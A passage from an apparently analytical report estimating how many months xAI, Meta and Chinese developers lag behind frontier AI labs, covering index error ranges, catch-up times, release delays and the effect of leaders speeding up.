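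This answer helps someone choose a model today but is poorly suited to measuring a lag. The separate Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis describes as a scale "that stays consistent over time", should remove errors from comparing versions. It won't remove the disagreement with the ECI if the two scales continue to use different mixes of tests.

Improving the tests is harder than improving the statistics. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argued that raising scores is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than anyone has of how to build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. If so, the indices will keep changing, and each new version will place some trailing companies closer to the leaders and others further behind.

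### How much error to allow

The effect of each choice on Grok 4.6's lag gives a rough idea of the total error.

| Source of error | How the lag changes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's own score | From the top to the bottom of its 90% interval | 5.3 to 8.0 months |
| The leaders' scores | GPT-5.3 Codex just below Grok, or GPT-5.2 Pro just above it | 5.3 to 8.0 months |
| The rule for dating | Near-ties count as equal, or the trend line sets the date | 5.3 to 7.0 months |
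| The choice of index | Artificial Analysis in August, or the ECI | 2.1 to 6.2 months |

These ranges have half-widths of about 1.4, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 months. Independent errors partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root, which gives 2.9 months. This is a reasoned guess, not a confidence interval, because the ranges are not all of the same statistical kind and the errors may not be fully independent.

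For a well-tested model from 2025 or 2026, a lag measured on a single index is uncertain by about plus or minus three months, so a reported lag of six months means between three and nine. Both indices are available for Grok 4.6, and the most reasonable estimate of its lag is about four months, with a range of roughly two to seven. These estimates cover only released models, and the companies' internal models could be closer together or further apart.

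An error of three months makes many of the finer comparisons unreliable. Grok 4.6 was 6.2 months behind on the ECI and Muse Spark 1.2 was 5.9, a difference too small to show whether xAI or Meta was ahead. A follower that appears to be one or two months behind may be level with the leading labs, and one that briefly comes first may still be a few months behind in most kinds of work.

These errors cast much less doubt on long lags. Meta was 18.8 months behind just before it released Muse Spark, and no plausible combination of errors would put it near the frontier at that point.

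The allowance for error has to be much larger for older or less-tested models. When the frontier rose by only six points a year, an error of three points changed the estimated lag by six months on the trend line and could change it by more than a year by first match, as with Llama 3.1 405B. Amazon's Nova Pro is an older model and has very few scores. Almost all the evidence for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 comes from the company's own results, and its range of six to 14 months doesn't yet include any error from the choice of tests.

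## Does a six-month lag mean a follower would catch up in six months?

A follower six months behind would not necessarily catch up in six months. The lag measures how long ago the leading labs were at the follower's level, while the time to catch up depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. Between April 2025 and early February 2026, xAI was on average 5.9 months behind on the ECI and took 6.6 months to reach what was then the frontier. Meta was 11.8 months behind but took only 8.0 months.

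The difference between a follower's lag and the time it would need to catch up would matter most if the leading labs slowed down or stopped, because a government or a rival would want to know how soon another company could match them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that people inside both companies were debating whether to train new models at all.

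### How long followers took to match a given model

The table lists ten models that set the ECI frontier. The last three columns show how many months passed before xAI, Meta and the first Chinese developer released a model that scored at least as high. The times are calculated from Epoch AI's September data.

| Leading-lab model | Release date | ECI score | xAI | Meta | First Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
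| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 3.3 | 12.3 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
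| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | over 6.8 | over 6.8 | 5.3 |

By 1 September 2026, no follower had matched the three later records, set by GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Amazon and Microsoft are missing because the data include none of their models from after December 2024.

Over the first nine rows, xAI took an average of 6.8 months to match each model, and Meta took 10.9. Meta's average is high because it released nothing better than Llama 4 Maverick for a year, then matched the first seven models in the table at once with Muse Spark. Meta and xAI took almost the same time to match the next two.

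The averages are more reliable than any single row because some of these times depend on tiny differences in score. xAI needed 10.1 months to match o3 because Grok 4 had fallen 0.15 points short. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI scored Grok 4 at 147.43 and o3 at 147.27, which would make the time 2.8 months. The same edition put Muse Spark above GPT-5.2 Pro, which would cut Meta's time to match GPT-5.2 Pro from 7.8 months to 3.9.

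Leading labs can also be slow to match one another. Anthropic took 4.1 months to match GPT-5.2 Pro, but Google took about eight months (245 days), one day longer than xAI.

### From a lag to a catch-up time

The gap in points connects the two measures. It equals the lag multiplied by the pace at which the leader improved over that stretch. It also equals the catch-up time multiplied by the pace at which the follower will improve. Therefore:

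catch-up time = lag × (leader's past pace / follower's future pace)

A follower six months behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year must gain seven points to reach the leader's current score. That takes six months at the leader's pace, three months at twice that pace and a year at half of it.

Meta has caught up both much faster and much more slowly than its lag suggested. Llama 3 70B was 13.2 months behind when it came out in April 2024, but the leaders had improved so little over those 13.2 months that Meta passed April's best model only 3.2 months later, with Llama 3.1 405B. That model was 1.1 months behind at release, but Meta then took 8.4 months to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the leader when Llama 3.1 405B came out.

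Release days are a poor test, however, because the running lag is at its lowest then and the follower's whole wait for its next model is still ahead. The averages at the start of this section avoid this problem by including every day from 9 April 2025 to 4 February 2026. They are averages of each day's running lag and of the time until the follower matched that day's best score. The period ends on 4 February because neither company had matched the next record, GPT-5.3 Codex, by September. Leaving out the later records may make both companies look somewhat faster than they were.

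xAI's average lag and average catch-up time are close because it improved at roughly the leaders' pace. Meta's catch-up time was almost four months shorter than its lag because Muse Spark raised Meta's best score by 19.5 points at once.

In September 2026, Grok 4.6 was 6.3 points below Claude Fable 5, and Muse Spark 1.2 was 7.3 points below. Here too, the forecast time for each company to catch up depends on which of its earlier models the trend starts from.

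| Company | Trend measured from | Points gained a year | Time to reach Claude Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | 12.7 | 6.0 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 8.5 | 9.0 months |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.6 | 5.3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8.0 | 11.0 months |

Meta's forecast doubles if the trend starts a year later, and there is no clear reason to prefer either starting date. The newer Grok 4.7 and Muse Wonder models could already have changed xAI's and Meta's pace, but they have no ECI scores.

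In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines that put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind the US frontier. It projected from the same lines that Chinese models would reach 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027. scaling01 reported this as a forward-looking gap of 11 months (range about nine to 14), counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April. The wait is under eight months if counted from Kimi K3's release in July, so much of the apparent difference between the six-month and 11-month gaps comes from the starting date.

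### If the leading labs stopped

When xAI matched GPT-5 in February 2026, the frontier was already 6.2 points higher, so xAI was still behind. If the leading labs had stopped at GPT-5, the same Grok model would have put xAI in front.

It is less clear whether a follower would reach the leaders' last score faster or more slowly than the table suggests. The times in the table come from a period when xAI and Meta were spending heavily and could study what the leaders released and published. A halt could change both the followers' spending and their access to the leaders' work.

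A follower might catch up in less than six months, partly because copying is easier than discovering. scaling01 argues that followers can learn from the frontier which direction to take. They can also use distillation, which loosely includes having a stronger model grade their own model's work. The leaders' last models would presumably stay on sale, so this help would continue. Researchers who could no longer train new models at a leading lab might also move to a company that still did.

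But the followers in the table could always learn from models stronger than the one they were trying to match. By the time xAI matched GPT-5, for instance, the public could use Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex. After a halt, no stronger model would appear, so a follower would have to gain the last few points with only the target model to learn from. None of the observed times comes from that situation.

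Distillation may also transfer some abilities much better than others. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was close to Claude Opus 4.8 on many coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported, but it only equaled the older Claude Opus 4.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. scaling01 takes this as tentative evidence of distillation, because the leading labs block many requests in dangerous fields, which makes it hard for a rival to copy their models' answers in those fields.

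Leading labs also know things that their products do not reveal. When METR studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it evidently believes that its rivals still lack some useful knowledge.

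Investors might give a follower more money once it had a chance to lead, or they might see less need to hurry. If a government ordered the halt, the rules might also apply to xAI and Meta.

Seven or eight months is a reasonable first guess for how long xAI or Meta would need to match the leaders' last public model if they kept up their spending. It could take longer because they would have no stronger model to learn from, and a year would not be surprising.

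### Models that outsiders cannot use

This estimate covers only public models. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones. One was a research version of Claude that an Anthropic mathematician used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A follower that matched the best public score would still trail these models.

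Not every unreleased model is a large advance. In August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and other work but which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

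Estimates of the usual delay between finishing a model and releasing it vary widely. Epoch AI describes a gap of "weeks or months" between the end of training and a public announcement. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives two examples of long delays at OpenAI, which finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. Redwood Research adds that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition.

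Safety concerns have since worked against that tendency. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic had been withholding Mythos from the general public for four months. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released the model in early September and at first limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported it would.

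Release delays distort the measured lag only if they differ between companies. Suppose a leader holds a finished model for three months and a follower holds its own for one. If the follower releases its model six months after the leader, it finished that model eight months after the leader did.

Grok 4's measured lag may be too short because it is counted from o3's release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. If the December version was as good as the released one, Grok 4 was 6.6 months behind when it was released, rather than 2.8.

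However, there is little evidence that followers release their models sooner than leaders do. Grok 4.8 still had no general release more than two months after its main training was due to end, and Meta had stronger models in development when it launched Muse Spark 1.3. Ordinary release delays could therefore make the lag in public scores either longer or shorter than the real one. But reports of models held back for safety come mostly from the leading labs, which makes it more likely that public scores understate the gap.

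The leading labs might also stop releasing their best models while they keep training new ones. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. One pointed out that a lab can distill its best model into cheaper ones and sell only those, which also keeps rivals from distilling the original.

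The public frontier would then rise slowly or not at all, and the measured lag of xAI and Meta would shrink even if the leaders were pulling away. scaling01 suspected in July that this was partly why Kimi K3 seemed so close to the front. The suspicion looks reasonable in hindsight, since OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6 Astra seven weeks after Kimi K3.

### When the leaders speed up

METR estimated that, in October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the earlier pace. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

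A doubling for the whole frontier is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models. Anthropic had also improved comparatively slowly before, which makes its recent progress look like a larger change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that public models alone could still show a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The faster trend becomes clear only with Anthropic's internal models.

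The lag is slow to reflect a change in pace. Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 14 points a year, with the follower six months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace.

| Time since the leader sped up | Gap in points | Follower's lag | Time to reach the leader's current score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 7 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 10.5 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 14 | 6 months | 12 months |
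| 12 months | 21 | 9 months | 18 months |

For the first half year after the leader speeds up, the lag stays the same, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old pace. Over the same period, the catch-up time doubles. If the leading labs sped up during 2026, a steady six-month lag for xAI would not prove that xAI had kept up.

The example may be too pessimistic in assuming that the follower never speeds up. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. xAI and Meta can also use AI in their research, although their best tools may be some months behind Anthropic's internal ones. If they got the same boost six months later, they would repeat the leader's progress with a six-month delay, so the lag and the catch-up time would both stay at six months while the gap in points doubled.

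A follower can also match a one-off jump in capability more easily than a faster rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. A follower can recover the jump by learning the new technique, as Meta did with Muse Spark, but to keep up with the steeper trend it has to sustain the faster pace.

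### Reaching the frontier and moving it

A company that can match an old score may still be unable to set a new record. Epoch AI's September table marks 23 record-setting models. OpenAI made 14 of them, Google DeepMind five, Anthropic four, and second-tier US developers none.

Grok 4 came closest, but xAI then released nothing better for seven months. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate, so it has to find out for itself which ideas are worth the cost of a large training run. Grok 4's brief lead on the Artificial Analysis index suggests that xAI can do this for some kinds of task. If the leading labs stopped, further progress would depend on this ability, which neither xAI nor Meta has yet shown on the broader index.

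Another company might also reach the leaders' last score before Meta or xAI did. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 157.33 points on the ECI and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had 156.42, both ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 (156.15) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (155.16). Chinese developers matched six of the ten models in the first table before xAI did, although this compares one company with all of a country's developers.

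Kimi K3's lead over the two US companies is small. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its score, 154.74 to 159.70, covers most of the interval for Grok 4.6. The score has also changed from the preliminary 155.53 that scaling01 calculated from the first results in July. Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

Kimi K3 could also shorten catch-up times, because Moonshot presented it as an open-weight model. A company with enough hardware can start from such a model instead of its own, as Microsoft once did with DeepSeek-R1. Amazon and Microsoft might then get within several points of the frontier much faster than their own records suggest, but they would still have to close the remaining gap themselves.
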